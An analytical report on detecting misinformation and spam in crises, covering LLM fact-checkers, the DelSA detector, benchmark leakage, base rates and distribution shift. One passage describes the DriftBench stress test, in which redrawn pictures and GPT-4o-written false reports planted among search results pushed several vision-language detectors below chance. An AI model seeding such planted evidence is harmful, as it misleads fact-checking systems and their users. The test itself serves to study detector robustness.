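The system should abstain. The water company is a reliable source, but its notice describes the dam as it was at 09:30. The 40 posts could come from 40 witnesses or be copies of one rumour. A system that trusts official sources over ordinary users will answer "false", and one that counts sources will answer "true". If the company confirms the breach at 14:50, either system can then answer correctly, but by then the warning is of little use to people in the valley. A better language model might abstain more reliably at 14:10, but it still couldn't verify the posts, because nobody has yet published a reliable report of the dam's current state.

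In DeVerna and Yan's experiment, the models' performance depended heavily on the evidence they were given. Web search helped only moderately, although PolitiFact's verdicts were online. When the researchers instead supplied PolitiFact's own summaries, the models' macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for the six ratings, rose by 233% on average. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, a score that more than triples must have started below about 0.3. PolitiFact also supplied the ratings that counted as correct. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can apply a finished fact-check, but one is usually not available in the first hours of a crisis.

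### Evidence that is out of date

Search results can be out of date even when their source is reliable. On 8 August 2026, Walters and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. The model ran one search, received 18 results, opened none of them and answered yes, citing an old article on PayPal's site. Enrique Lores had replaced him on 1 March.

Such errors were uncommon. With search, Luna and six set-ups of open-weight models (which anyone can download) correctly answered between 86% and 95% of the open questions on which they did not abstain. They often relied on snippets, the short extracts a search engine displays. When the models answered without opening a page, 6.4% of their answers were out of date, compared with 1.3% when they opened a page and cited it.

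Harder questions might explain part of that difference, so the researchers also put the right page directly into the prompt. When gemma-4-31b had to find the page itself, it accepted an outdated claim about a footballer's club in 14 of 50 cases. With the page in the prompt, it accepted none. But a model can process the right evidence and still answer from its training. A smaller model, qwen3-8b, accepted the outdated claim in 8 of 49 cases even with the page in the prompt. In the failed cases, its internal calculations ranked the player's new club higher at first, but the old club overtook it in the final layers.

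These facts were also much easier to check than most claims in a crisis, because each had a page with the correct answer, and that answer did not change from hour to hour.

### DelSA and the order of events

An article can mislead by putting real events in the wrong order. For example, Ebor's Post Office opened in 1868, closed in 1869 and reopened in 1910. An article that places the opening last is misleading, but a system that checks each event separately will find support for all three. *Beyond the Evidence Coherence Trap* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of such articles and a detector for them, DelSA.

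The dataset, ChronoFake, contains 30,706 articles generated from real events described in Wikipedia. Of these, 9,925 describe real events but claim they happened in the wrong order. Another 10,390 are true and tell events in order, and 10,391 are true but use flashbacks. Without the flashback articles, a detector could succeed by flagging any article that did not mention events in date order.

DelSA first uses a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, to list an article's events and work out the order in which they happened according to the article. It then retrieves sentences from Wikipedia that might describe each event. The language model scores each sentence from 0 to 1 on six criteria, including whether it describes the same action, whether the participants have the same roles and whether the timing fits. A small neural network combines the six scores and picks the best sentence.

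The program then sorts the events by the dates in the chosen sentences and subtracts each event's position in the article's order from its position in the evidence. For the misleading post office article, the calculation is:

| Event | Position in the evidence | Position claimed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Closure | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Reopening | 3 | 2 | +1 |

If the system has chosen the right evidence, the differences are zero for a true article, even one with flashbacks. A classifier built on BERT uses these differences, the events and the evidence to decide whether the article is fake. During training, the language model also revises its rules for scoring evidence, using cases where a change of evidence turned the classifier's answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

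After training on other ChronoFake articles, DelSA was 89.2% accurate on ChronoFake, compared with 81.9% for the best competitor, DRES, which reads only the article's text. Wang and colleagues also trained the detectors on two datasets and tested them on a third. PolitiFact and GossipCop are the two parts of FakeNewsNet, the collection that Zhou and colleagues examined.

| Test dataset | Always choosing the commoner label | DelSA, trained on the same dataset | DelSA, dataset unseen | DRES, dataset unseen |
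|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 52.8% | 93.2% | 78.9% | 82.1% |
| GossipCop | 66.7% | 86.9% | 70.5% | 66.1% |
| ChronoFake | 67.7% | 89.2% | 69.7% | 66.4% |

The table doesn't support Wang and colleagues' claim that DelSA generalises strongly to GossipCop and ChronoFake. On unseen ChronoFake articles, DelSA was only two points more accurate than a program that labels every article true. DelSA's accuracy and F1 together imply that it caught fewer than one in ten fakes. It seems to learn to detect a false order of events only when its training data contains examples. It also takes its evidence from Wikipedia, which has little information about an emergency in the first hour.

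### Supplying a smaller classifier

In DelSA, the language model supplies scores and a smaller classifier makes the decision. When Wang and colleagues let the language model decide instead, the results got worse on all three datasets. In an earlier system, ARG, a language model writes out its reasoning about an article to guide a smaller detector. In Wang and colleagues' tests, ARG was 92.6% accurate on PolitiFact, compared with 85.0% for BERT alone. The gain was smaller on GossipCop (85.2% against 82.8%) and ChronoFake (81.1% against 79.7%).

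This arrangement still takes much more computation than an ordinary classifier. For an article with five events, DelSA calls the language model six times, once to list the events and once per event to score the evidence, and then runs the BERT-based classifier. A random forest that uses account metadata doesn't call a language model at all, and Yang and colleagues' version could check millions of accounts a day. A large platform would therefore do better to run simple classifiers on everything and have a language model check only selected posts, although it would then miss any false post that the simple classifiers did not flag.

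### Posts with pictures

Vision-language models process images as well as text. Typically, an encoder divides a picture into small patches and converts each into a list of numbers, which the model processes together with the numbers for the words. This lets the model compare a photograph with its caption. *The Paradigm Shift* (Ai, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these detectors, separates three properties of a post: whether someone has altered the picture, whether the picture and text agree, and whether the post is trying to manipulate its readers. Developers can use a vision-language model as it is, fine-tune it on labelled posts, or have it reason in several steps with outside evidence, which costs more per post.

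Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Drifting Away from Truth*, tested what happens when people use generative AI to vary news posts. Their test set, DriftBench, has 16,000 items, each with a picture and a caption. The researchers started from 2,000 genuine news items and 2,000 false ones that paired a photograph with a caption from a different report. They then made six kinds of variant:

- For genuine items, they had an image generator called FLUX redraw the picture, had GPT-4o rephrase the caption, or did both.
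- For false items, they had FLUX redraw the picture, had GPT-4o write a new false caption, or generated both a false caption and a picture to match it.

Three graduate students compared 160 of the varied genuine items with the originals and judged that nearly all had kept their meaning.

The table shows accuracy on items where FLUX had redrawn the picture but the caption was unchanged. Half the items were genuine, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. For the last column, GPT-4o wrote false reports supporting or refuting the caption, and the researchers added these to the search results.

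| Detector | Original picture | Redrawn picture | Redrawn picture and planted evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 83.3% | 64.4% | 44.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.3% | 72.4% | 66.7% |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 73.7% | 63.7% | 37.2% |
| CMIE | 90.9% | 72.4% | 66.8% |
| SNIFFER | 84.3% | 73.5% | 70.3% |
| LEMMA | 79.6% | 68.9% | 41.9% |

Redrawing the pictures lowered the average F1 by 14.8 points. The first three detectors are general-purpose models, and the other three were built to detect misinformation. Much stronger models have since replaced all three general-purpose ones, so the accuracy figures are out of date.

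Most of the additional errors were false alarms. GPT-4o mini recognised 75.6% of the genuine items with their original pictures but only 35.7% with redrawn ones, while it caught slightly more of the false items than before. Whether all of these were errors is debatable. Li and colleagues count a redrawn item as genuine because its caption is true and the picture still matches it, but many people would call an AI-generated picture of a real bushfire misleading if it looked like a news photograph.

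The false alarms may also come partly from how the detectors got their evidence. The researchers searched for web pages containing each picture and gave the detectors the pages' titles. A newly generated picture appears on few pages or none, and so does a genuine photograph that a witness took five minutes ago.

Planted evidence made three of the detectors worse than guessing. LEMMA lost 27 points, more than any other detector, although Li and colleagues describe it and CMIE, both purpose-built, as more stable under this attack. The test makes the attack easy, because the researchers put the false reports directly among the evidence, while a real attacker would first have to get them to rank highly in a search engine.

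### Chatbots as fact-checkers in breaking news

People on social media already use chatbots to check facts. On X, anyone can reply to a post with "@grok is this true?", and Grok, the platform's chatbot, typically answers within seconds. Researchers counted more than 1.5 million such requests in English to Grok and Perplexity, another AI tool, between February and September 2025.

News reports from 2025 describe many failures. During the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan, users who asked chatbots to verify claims received more falsehoods, according to The Star's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025). *Grok shows 'flaws' in fact-checking Israel-Iran war* (Chopra, 2025) describes a study that found Grok's answers about that war inaccurate and contradictory. The Independent reported that after a stabbing attack on a train in England, Google Lens linked the attack to a video that was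 almost certainly AI-generated.

DW and 21 other public broadcasters found similar problems in a broader test of how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. The assistants misrepresented the news in 45% of their answers, but the broadcasters also assessed sourcing and context, so some of these answers may have contained no false statement. The broadcasters found that assistants had particular trouble with "fast-moving stories with rapidly changing or updating information" (quoted in Tech Brew, 2025).

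Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, ran a test that comes closer to the conditions of a crisis. From February 2026, its reporters questioned Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models about each claim just before publishing their own article on it. In five months they found 39 major errors. Grok identified a video of a fire in Glasgow as Tel Aviv under attack by Iranian missiles, and ChatGPT matched it to a 2024 fire in Tel Aviv. Both also treated a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as real. Full Fact does not give the total number of answers, so an error rate can't be calculated.

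Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a channel for developers, and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them. OpenAI objected that the reporters had supplied links to posts instead of the images themselves. These are fair points about what ordinary users would have seen, but Google ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, when fact-checks of many of the claims were probably online.

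Published fact-checks improved some of the models' answers. When Full Fact's reporters asked again after publishing their articles, every model that had accepted a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window corrected its answer. Grok and one Gemini model also cited Full Fact's articles to debunk other claims. But Grok still accepted the picture of the human chain, and two Gemini models still accepted an AI-generated image of Earth supposedly from the Artemis II mission.

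IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026) describes how chatbots disagreed in September 2026 about an altered photograph from a White House dinner for Xi Jinping. Grok repeatedly identified it as authentic, ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it, and Copilot cited insufficient evidence. Copilot's answer was safer than Grok's but less useful than ChatGPT's and Gemini's, because an original photograph from Getty was available for comparison.

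Collections of striking errors can make chatbots look worse than they usually are. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand compared Grok's verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers. In an early sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while they agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. In a later version with 188 posts, the figures were 57.9% and 59.3%. The test is imprecise because the fact-checkers often disagreed, but it gives little reason to think that Grok was much worse than a human fact-checker on an ordinary mix of posts. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, concludes that Grok may be right more often than wrong across many posts, but strongly advises against relying on it for a single check of fast-moving news or pictures of conflict.

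Grok rarely declines to judge whether a post is true. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Among the posts for which they could recover an answer, Grok judged 40.0% true and 37.9% false, gave a mixed verdict on 20.0% and declined to judge 2.1%. Some of the mixed verdicts may have expressed uncertainty. Only 30.4% of the answers named a source or gave a link, so most users would have had trouble checking the evidence.

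According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*, leading chatbots gave no answer to 31% of its test questions in August 2024 but answered all of them a year later, after gaining live web search. Over the same period, the rate at which they repeated false information nearly doubled, to 35%. If the earlier rate was about 18% of all questions, the chatbots repeated false information in about 26% of the answers they gave, so answering more questions does not by itself explain the whole rise. The questions they had declined may have been harder. NewsGuard also blames unreliable websites, some of which propagandists had created for chatbots to find.

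## How far can published accuracy figures be trusted?

A detector that scores above 90% in a test can still be wrong about most of the accounts it flags on a real network. This often happens because spam and falsehood are much more common in the test data than on the network. Scores can also be too high because the detector's training data included reworded versions of the test rumours, or because the labels record something other than whether a claim is true.

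### Rare targets and balanced tests

Suppose 1,000 of a network's 100,000 accounts belong to spammers, a base rate of 1%. A detector with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% would catch 900 spammers but also flag 4,950 of the 99,000 legitimate accounts. Only 900 of the 5,850 flagged accounts would belong to spammers, a precision of about 15%.

Researchers who tested the same detector on equal numbers of spammers and legitimate accounts would get a very different impression.

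| | Balanced test set | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Spammers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Legitimate accounts | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| Spammers flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Legitimate accounts flagged | 50 | 4,950 |
| Precision | 95% | 15% |
| F1 | 0.92 | 0.26 |
| Balanced accuracy | 92.5% | 92.5% |

The detector is equally good at recognising each kind of account in both columns. Precision falls only because there are 99 times as many legitimate accounts to make mistakes about. For a base rate *b*, recall *R* and false positive rate *F*:

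precision = *bR* / (*bR* + (1 − *b*)*F*)

To reach 90% precision on this network with the same recall, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.1%, fifty times lower. The balanced test set is too small to confirm such a low rate. At that rate, its 1,000 legitimate accounts would produce one false alarm on average, and could easily produce none or three by chance.

Balanced datasets are useful because a random sample of 5,000 accounts from this network would contain only about 50 spammers, which is very few to learn from. But it is a mistake to present the precision or F1 from a balanced test as what a platform would get. Anyone who knows the base rate can correct the precision with the formula, but for misinformation the base rate is usually a guess.

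Even a moderate imbalance between real and fake posts can make a detector look better than it is. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Variety Is the Spice of Life*, trained detectors on Weibo news posts from 2010 to 2017 and tested them on posts from 2018. BERT was 84.3% accurate, but its F1 score on the fake posts was only 0.61. Because only 754 of the 3,711 test posts were fake, a program that labeled every post real would have been 79.7% accurate.

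A dataset can also leave out most of the posts a platform has to judge. PHEME, a widely used set of Twitter conversations about breaking news, contains 1,972 rumours among 5,802 tweets in its five largest events. According to *ISBC* (2026), the tweets had at least 100 retweets in four of these events and at least 25 in the fifth. A score on PHEME is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector works on posts that hardly anyone has shared yet.

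### One rumour on both sides of the split

A random split divides the posts between the training and test sets by chance. This gives a fair estimate of accuracy if the posts are independent of each other and new posts will resemble them. Posts that spread rumours are not independent, because many people post the same rumour within a few days.

The way researchers collect rumours can inflate accuracy figures. For the Twitter15 and Twitter16 datasets, they took stories that someone had already checked, searched for tweets with matching keywords, and gave every tweet about a story the same label. Wu and Hooi (2022), in *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks*, found that the largest story in Twitter15 was the death of the actor Paul Walker. It has 80 tweets, all labelled true, and 78 of them contain his name. A random split puts some of these tweets in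 the training set and some in the test set, so a classifier can learn that "Paul Walker" means "true" and label the test tweets correctly without learning anything about rumours.

*It's about Time* (Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras, 2023) found ten nearly identical tweets mourning the driver who died with Paul Walker. Six were in the training set and four in the test set, and BERT classified all four correctly. The paper also found that in a random split of Twitter15, 35 of 149 test posts differed from a training post by no more than about 20 characters. In a chronological split, with older posts for training and newer ones for testing, only 3 of 148 did.

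However, these near-copies explain little of the high score. BERT classified 137 of the 149 posts in the random split correctly, or 92%. Without the 35 near-copies, it classified 102 of 114 correctly, or 89%. In the chronological split, it classified only 57% correctly. Most of the gap must have another cause, probably posts that discuss a familiar story in different words. If so, deleting duplicates before a random split will not fix the problem.

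A post's date can also reveal its label. In Twitter16 and in the Weibo dataset from 2016, Mu and colleagues found that the rumours and the other posts came from different periods. Any word that dates a post, such as the name of a new film, is then a clue to its label. An ordinary chronological split would have left only one kind of post in the test set, so they sorted each kind by date separately and trained on the oldest 70% of each.

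### Training on old rumours, testing on new ones

These first experiments used only the text of the posts. In a later and larger study, Mu and colleagues asked whether detectors that also use comments, profiles or pictures cope better with unfamiliar rumours. They used five datasets: Twitter15 (1,490 posts), Twitter16 (818), Weibo 16 (4,664), Weibo 20 (6,068) and Sun-MM (2,374 tweets with pictures). They tested five kinds of model:

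- A support vector machine (SVM), a simple classifier that adds up weighted features, used the TF-IDF weights of the post's words and profile data such as follower count and verified status.
- BERT used only the original post.
- Bi-GCN, the graph network for cascades, used the post and its tree of comments.
- A hierarchical transformer used the post and its comments in sequence.
- A hybrid model combined BERT with a transformer for images.

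Each split used 70% of the posts for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing. The forward split trained on the oldest posts and tested on the newest, and the backward split did the reverse. The table gives the average accuracy over three runs.

| Dataset and model | Random split | Forward split | Backward split |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Twitter15** (guessing: 24.0%) | | | |
| SVM | 73.9% | 41.3% | 35.3% |
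| BERT | 61.5% | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Bi-GCN | 83.8% | 41.5% | 49.8% |
| **Twitter16** (guessing: 24.8%) | | | |
| SVM | 70.9% | 37.3% | 38.0% |
| BERT | 59.8% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Bi-GCN | 85.4% | 48.9% | 51.7% |
| **Weibo 16** (guessing: 49.3%) | | | |
| SVM | 90.6% | 82.3% | 75.2% |
| BERT | 91.8% | 88.9% | 80.9% |
| Bi-GCN | 89.2% | 84.3% | 76.2% |
| Hierarchical transformer | 95.5% | 94.6% | 79.2% |
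| **Weibo 20** (guessing: 50.1%) | | | |
| SVM | 87.0% | 68.0% | 80.1% |
| BERT | 92.0% | 73.8% | 89.8% |
| Hierarchical transformer | 95.9% | 85.0% | 94.0% |
| **Sun-MM** (guessing: 51.4%) | | | |
| SVM | 78.3% | 68.9% | 77.1% |
| BERT | 83.9% | 70.8% | 80.7% |
| Hybrid | 85.3% | 70.7% | 82.1% |

Every model did best on the random split. Bi-GCN's accuracy on Twitter15 halved when it was tested on later rumours, though it stayed well above guessing. Averages can hide worse failures, such as the SVM's F1 on true rumours in Twitter15, which fell from 0.80 to 0.09, below the 0.24 expected from guessing.

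The results on Sun-MM are also worse than they look, because random guessing is too easy a baseline for an unbalanced dataset. About 71% of its posts have the same label, so if the newest posts have a similar mix, always choosing that label would have matched the best forward score.

The hierarchical transformer lost less than one point on the later rumours in Weibo 16, but this is weak evidence that it can handle unfamiliar rumours. It lost 16 points in the backward split of the same dataset, and on Weibo 20 it had a large loss in the forward split and a small one in the backward split. Mu and colleagues suggest that models in backward splits benefit from recurring rumours, but that doesn't explain the large backward loss on Weibo 16.

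### Taking away the original post

To find out what the models had learned from the surrounding information, Mu and colleagues retrained some of them without the original posts. On Twitter15, the SVM then had only profile data, and its accuracy was 38% in the random and forward splits and 36% in the backward split. Without the text, the choice of split made little difference, but accuracy in the random split fell from about 50 points above guessing to about 14.

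On Weibo 16, by contrast, the SVM was 93.6% accurate on later posts from profile data alone. But the posts labelled as non-rumours came from mainstream news organisations, whose accounts the SVM could probably recognise from their follower counts and verified status. Its accuracy is therefore not good evidence that it could tell true posts from false ones.

The hierarchical transformer, using only the comments, was 93.8% accurate on later posts in Weibo 16. Comments on the false rumours often contained words such as "false", "really?" and "truth", while comments on the news posts were more about daily life. Doubt in the replies is a genuine signal, unlike the type of account. But posts in this dataset have an average of 804 comments, many of which usually appeared after someone had debunked the rumour. The score doesn't show how accurate the model would be with only the first ten comments.

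Mu and colleagues conclude that most of the surrounding information is not tied to a particular time. The Twitter results fit this conclusion, but the Weibo results fit it less well. Using only comments, the transformer was 92.9% accurate on Weibo 16 in the random split and 73.0% accurate in the backward one. On Weibo 20, its accuracy fell from 92.5% to 85.1% in the forward split. The accuracy of a model that used only images also fell on later posts in Sun-MM, from 72.6% to 65.5%, and they found that people had illustrated similar rumours, such as those about a plane crash, with similar photographs.

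### Holding out a whole event

A chronological split can still put posts about one long-running story in both the training and test sets. Researchers can prevent this by training on some events and testing on another. PHEME suits this method because it covers nine separate events, including the Charlie Hebdo attack, the Sydney siege and the Germanwings crash. Professional journalists labelled its rumours as true, false or unverified. In leave-one-event-out testing, researchers train a model on eight of these events, test it on the ninth, and repeat until they have tested on every event.

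Khoo, Chieu and colleagues (2020) made the cleanest comparison in *Interpretable Rumor Detection in Microblogs by Attending to User Interactions*, using the same model and PHEME's five largest events. With a random split, the model's macro F1 over the three labels was 0.77. This fell to 0.40 when they tested it on events it had not seen in training, while random guessing would score about 0.32.

Other researchers found smaller but still large drops, as the table shows.

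| | What the model decides | Measure | Random split | Unseen events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khoo and colleagues | True, false or unverified | Macro F1 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Wu and Hooi, best of eight models | True, false, unverified or non-rumour | Accuracy | 69% | 43% |
| Mu and colleagues, BERT | Rumour or non-rumour | Macro F1 | 0.85 | 0.71 |

The loss was smallest when the model only had to recognise a rumour, not judge its truth. This may be because people word unverified claims in similar ways from one event to the next, for instance with "reports that" or "unconfirmed", while whether a claim turns out to be true depends on the event.

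Wu and Hooi also split Twitter15 and Twitter16 so that no event appeared in both the training and test data. The best accuracy on Twitter16 fell from 90.2% to 44.3%. They then gave a model other posts by the same publisher, and its accuracy was on average 14% higher than the best competitor's. But the same publisher could still appear in both the training and test data, which may explain part of that gain.

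In *Evaluating the generalisability of neural rumour verification models*, Kochkina, Hossain and colleagues (2022) tested five models on all nine PHEME events, using four labels. Bi-GCN was 55.5% accurate on unseen events, compared with 88.6% on Twitter15 with random splits. About 63% of the PHEME conversations are non-rumours, so labelling every conversation a non-rumour would be more accurate than using Bi-GCN. The best of the five models, BERT, scored 62.8%.

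The average over PHEME's events should also be interpreted with care, because the events differ greatly in size and in their mix of labels. *All-in-one* (2018) points out that the four smaller events each consist of a single false or unverified rumour. A model's result on one of these events may therefore depend on how it classifies one story.

Moving a model to another dataset is harder still. When Kochkina and colleagues trained Bi-GCN on Twitter15 and tested it on PHEME, its accuracy was 17.9%. A simpler network, branchLSTM, which had come last on Twitter15, came first in this test. So a leaderboard based on one dataset may not show which model is best for another, or how accurate it will be.

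They also tested the models on 775 conversations about COVID-19 rumours, where Bi-GCN trained on Twitter15 classified 12.3% correctly. That figure exaggerates the failure because every conversation in this test was labelled true or false, but the model could also answer "unverified" or "non-rumour", which always counted as wrong. One model scored zero because it gave only those two answers.

The original scores should perhaps have raised suspicion. Kochkina and colleagues cite an estimate that people without professional training get about 60–65% of these judgements right. An accuracy near 90% on the same task could mean that models notice patterns people miss, but it is also what one would expect if the training data contained the answers.

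### Hindsight in newer tests

Splitting data by time is now more common, but random splits are still used. *From Leakage to Fidelity* (2025) reports that most papers on a related task, predicting how far a cascade will spread, still assign cascades to the training and test sets at random. It also gives a small constructed example in which a proper time boundary reverses the conclusion.

Systems that search for evidence can also get the answer by finding a fact-check published after the claim. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) therefore excludes evidence from fact-checking sites, splits claims by date, and drops test claims whose verdict text also appears in the training data. These precautions are sensible, but the test also discards claims labelled as lacking enough evidence, so it can't measure whether a system recognises claims on which it should abstain.

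### What the labels stand for

Even when the training and test data are split perfectly, wrong labels can make accuracy figures unreliable. Twitter15 has errors because it labels whole stories rather than individual tweets. For example, Snopes had rated a claim about flight MH17 false because someone had fabricated a picture. Wu and Hooi found that the collection program had matched the words "Malaysian Airlines" and "photo" to a tweet linking to a genuine Reuters photograph. It labelled that tweet false too, so a detector that judged it correctly would be marked wrong.

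Twitter16 has a different flaw. Its creators balanced the labels by combining several earlier collections, one of which supplied only true rumours. Those rumours had spread unusually fast and drawn fewer reactions, so a model that analyses sharing could learn to recognise that collection and only appear to have learned how true rumours spread in general.

The same label can also mean different things in different datasets. In their COVID-19 data, Kochkina and colleagues labelled a conversation false if its first tweet agreed with a false claim and true if it disagreed. Twitter15 applies one label to everything about a story, so a tweet debunking a false rumour could be "true" in one dataset and "false" in the other. A model trained on one and tested on the other would lose accuracy even if it identified each tweet's meaning correctly.

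Some labels depend on the date. Wang and colleagues give the example of a report that Donald Trump had won the Electoral College, which was real in 2016 and fake in 2020. They describe the truth of a news item as changing with its social environment. More simply, the same words refer to a different election, and a dataset that records the date of each claim can handle this.

Labels for whole publishers measure the publisher's reliability rather than the credibility of each article. *Yesterday's News* uses 4.2 million articles published between 2017 and 2022 by 488 publishers, and gives each article its publisher's reliability rating. The researchers checked 157 articles by hand, from both reliable and unreliable publishers, and judged only 30 not credible. All but four of these came from publishers rated as questionable or conspiratorial, so the ratings are informative. But the non-credible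 articles from conspiracy sites were almost all about the subjects those sites were notorious for.

The researchers trained a BERT-like model on these labels and tested it on several kinds of material that were not in its training data. They measured its performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification.

| Test articles | Score on familiar material | Score on test articles |
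|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Other years | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| COVID-19, with none in training | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Less common topics | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Publishers absent from training | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Left-leaning publishers, with none in training | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Right-leaning publishers, with none in training | 0.56 | 0.19 |

The COVID-19 result is the best evidence here that a new event need not make a detector less accurate. The researchers attribute this to established publishers writing about the pandemic much as they had written about everything else. That is plausible, but it also limits what the result shows. Each article was labelled with its publisher's rating, whatever the article claimed, so the model could do well by recognising the kind of publisher, without being able to identify a false claim about COVID-19.

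The political results suggest that the model had learned the habits of broad groups of publishers. It probably hadn't just memorised individual publishers, because the same kind of model did poorly, scoring 0.18, when the researchers trained it to name the publisher of an article. A platform that used a model trained on centrist and left-leaning publishers would make far more mistakes about right-leaning ones, and a single overall score would not reveal this.

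The number of publishers also matters. The loss on unfamiliar publishers was about 0.1 with the full training data, but 0.5 when the researchers kept only the most prolific publisher of each class. Both training sets had hundreds of thousands of articles, so a model can be trained on a very large dataset and still learn little that applies to other publishers.

### What an accuracy report must state

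Readers need enough detail to estimate what a detector would do on their own data. A trustworthy report states:

- how many test items belong to each class, what base rate to expect in use, and the precision at that base rate;
- the threshold, and the recall and false positive rate it produces;
- how the researchers split the data, the dates on each side, and whether any event, publisher or account appears on both;
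- how well simple methods do, including always choosing the commoner label;
- which replies and search results the detector could use, and how long after the post they appeared;
- who made the labels, whether they judged claims, posts, stories or publishers, how often they disagreed, and which items the researchers discarded;
- separate results for each event, and how much the results vary between runs.

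Mu and colleagues recommend two further checks. One is to calculate accuracy after removing test posts that resemble rumours in the training set. This is useful but incomplete, since a program that compares wording will miss many posts that tell the same story in different words. The other is to train on one dataset and test on another from the same platform, such as Twitter15 and Twitter16.

In a hypothetical example, a team tests a detector on 50,000 posts from the first hour of ten events, all later than its training data. Journalists have since found 1,000 of the posts to be false. The detector flags 800 posts, of which 400 are false, so its precision is 50%, its recall is 40% and its false positive rate is 0.8%. Its accuracy is 98%, the same as if it had flagged nothing. A platform might still find it useful for choosing which posts to send to human reviewers, but not for removing posts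 automatically. If the results for each event show that 350 of the 400 correct flags came from two hoaxes that had circulated before, the platform should expect the detector to perform much worse on new rumours.

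## Why does a crisis make detectors fail?

Within hours, a crisis can change what people post, who is posting and how much of it is false, while a detector keeps the weights it learned from older data. A distribution shift is any difference between a detector's training data and the data it is used on. Some shifts do no harm and a few make detection easier, so the effect of a crisis depends on what has changed.

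### Three kinds of shift

Let *x* stand for the features of an item and *y* for its correct label, such as "scam" or "legitimate". *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) sorts shifts by which probability changes:

- Covariate shift changes P(x), how common each combination of features is. After an earthquake, posts that mention rubble and missing relatives go from rare to common.
- Label shift changes P(y), the base rate, while each class keeps its usual features. Scams might rise from 1% to 5% of posts because more swindlers are at work, using the same wording as before.
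- Concept shift, or concept drift, changes P(y|x), the probability of a label given the features. In ordinary times, a week-old account that asks strangers for money is probably a swindler's. After an earthquake it may well belong to someone who has lost a home.

A change in the base rate also changes P(y|x), but this is easy to correct if someone can measure the change. When scams go from 1% to 5% of posts, the odds that a random post is a scam go from 1:99 to 1:19, so a developer can multiply the odds behind every score by 99/19, or about 5.2. A post that scored 0.50 then scores 0.84. No single multiplication can correct the other changes in P(y|x), because some features become stronger signs of a scam while others weaken or reverse. Wan and colleagues tested an artificial version of this by reversing the link between tone and falsehood.

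Under covariate shift alone, the correct label for a given post stays the same, but the network can fill with kinds of posts that were rare in the training data.

Müller and Salathé (2020), in *Addressing machine learning concept drift reveals declining vaccine sentiment*, distinguish a change in what the classes mean from a change in the data alone, but consider the two very difficult, if not impossible, to separate in practice.

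### The "mask" filter in an epidemic

In the earlier example of a filter built from word counts, 10% of posts were spam, and "mask" appeared in 4% of spam and 0.1% of legitimate posts. Suppose that during an epidemic the word appears in 10% of legitimate posts and nothing else changes. These are the counts for 10,000 posts.

| | Before | During the epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Spam posts with "mask" | 40 of 1,000 | 40 of 1,000 |
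| Legitimate posts with "mask" | 9 of 9,000 | 900 of 9,000 |
| True probability that a post with "mask" is spam | 82% | 4% |
| The unchanged filter's estimate | 82% | 82% |

The likelihood ratio for "mask" has fallen from 40 to 4%/10%, or 0.4, so the word is now weak evidence that a post is legitimate. The filter still multiplies the odds of spam by 40. If it hides every post that contains "mask", it hides 900 legitimate posts instead of 9 and catches no more spam than before.

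One change in what ordinary people write has altered both P(x) and P(y|x), although the base rate of spam stays at 10%. The share of posts with "mask" rises from 0.5% to 9.4%, and the word goes from being evidence of spam to being evidence against it. Spammers would probably start selling masks too, but that couldn't make the word as strong a sign of spam as it was before. Even if every spam post mentioned masks, the likelihood ratio would be only 100%/10%, or 10, and a post with the word would have a 53% probability of being spam.

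Vocabulary changed in this way during COVID-19. Chen and Hasan (2021), in *Navigating the Kaleidoscope of COVID-19 Misinformation Using Deep Learning*, listed the ten most common words in tweets related to pandemic news. "Mask" joined the list in July 2020, "school" and "travel" became prominent in September, and "fauci" and "vaccine" appeared in November. P(x) therefore changed several times within one epidemic. The lists don't include how often spam used each word, so the fall from 82% to 4% is only an illustration.

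### What happens to each signal

The best evidence on account metadata comes from the invasion of Ukraine. In *How does Twitter account moderation work?*, Pierri, Luceri and colleagues (2022) studied 15 million accounts that tweeted about the war between 22 February and 28 April 2022. The number of accounts opened per day peaked around the invasion, and 863,017 of the accounts were new, meaning opened during those weeks. By 23 May, Twitter had suspended 14% of the new accounts but, judging by the totals, only 1.2% of the older ones.

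Account age was still informative, since new accounts were about twelve times as likely as older ones to be suspended. But a rule that flagged every new account would have had a precision of only 14%. It would have flagged more than 740,000 accounts that Twitter did not suspend and missed 58% of those it did. The same rule would have had a precision of 8.8% around the French presidential election that spring, so the usefulness of account age varies between events.

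Suspension is an imperfect label for abuse, since Twitter may have judged new accounts more harshly and missed some abusive ones. Pierri and colleagues found a rush of newcomers, most of whom kept their accounts, but they had no ordinary period for comparison, so they couldn't tell whether the invasion made account age a better or worse signal than usual.

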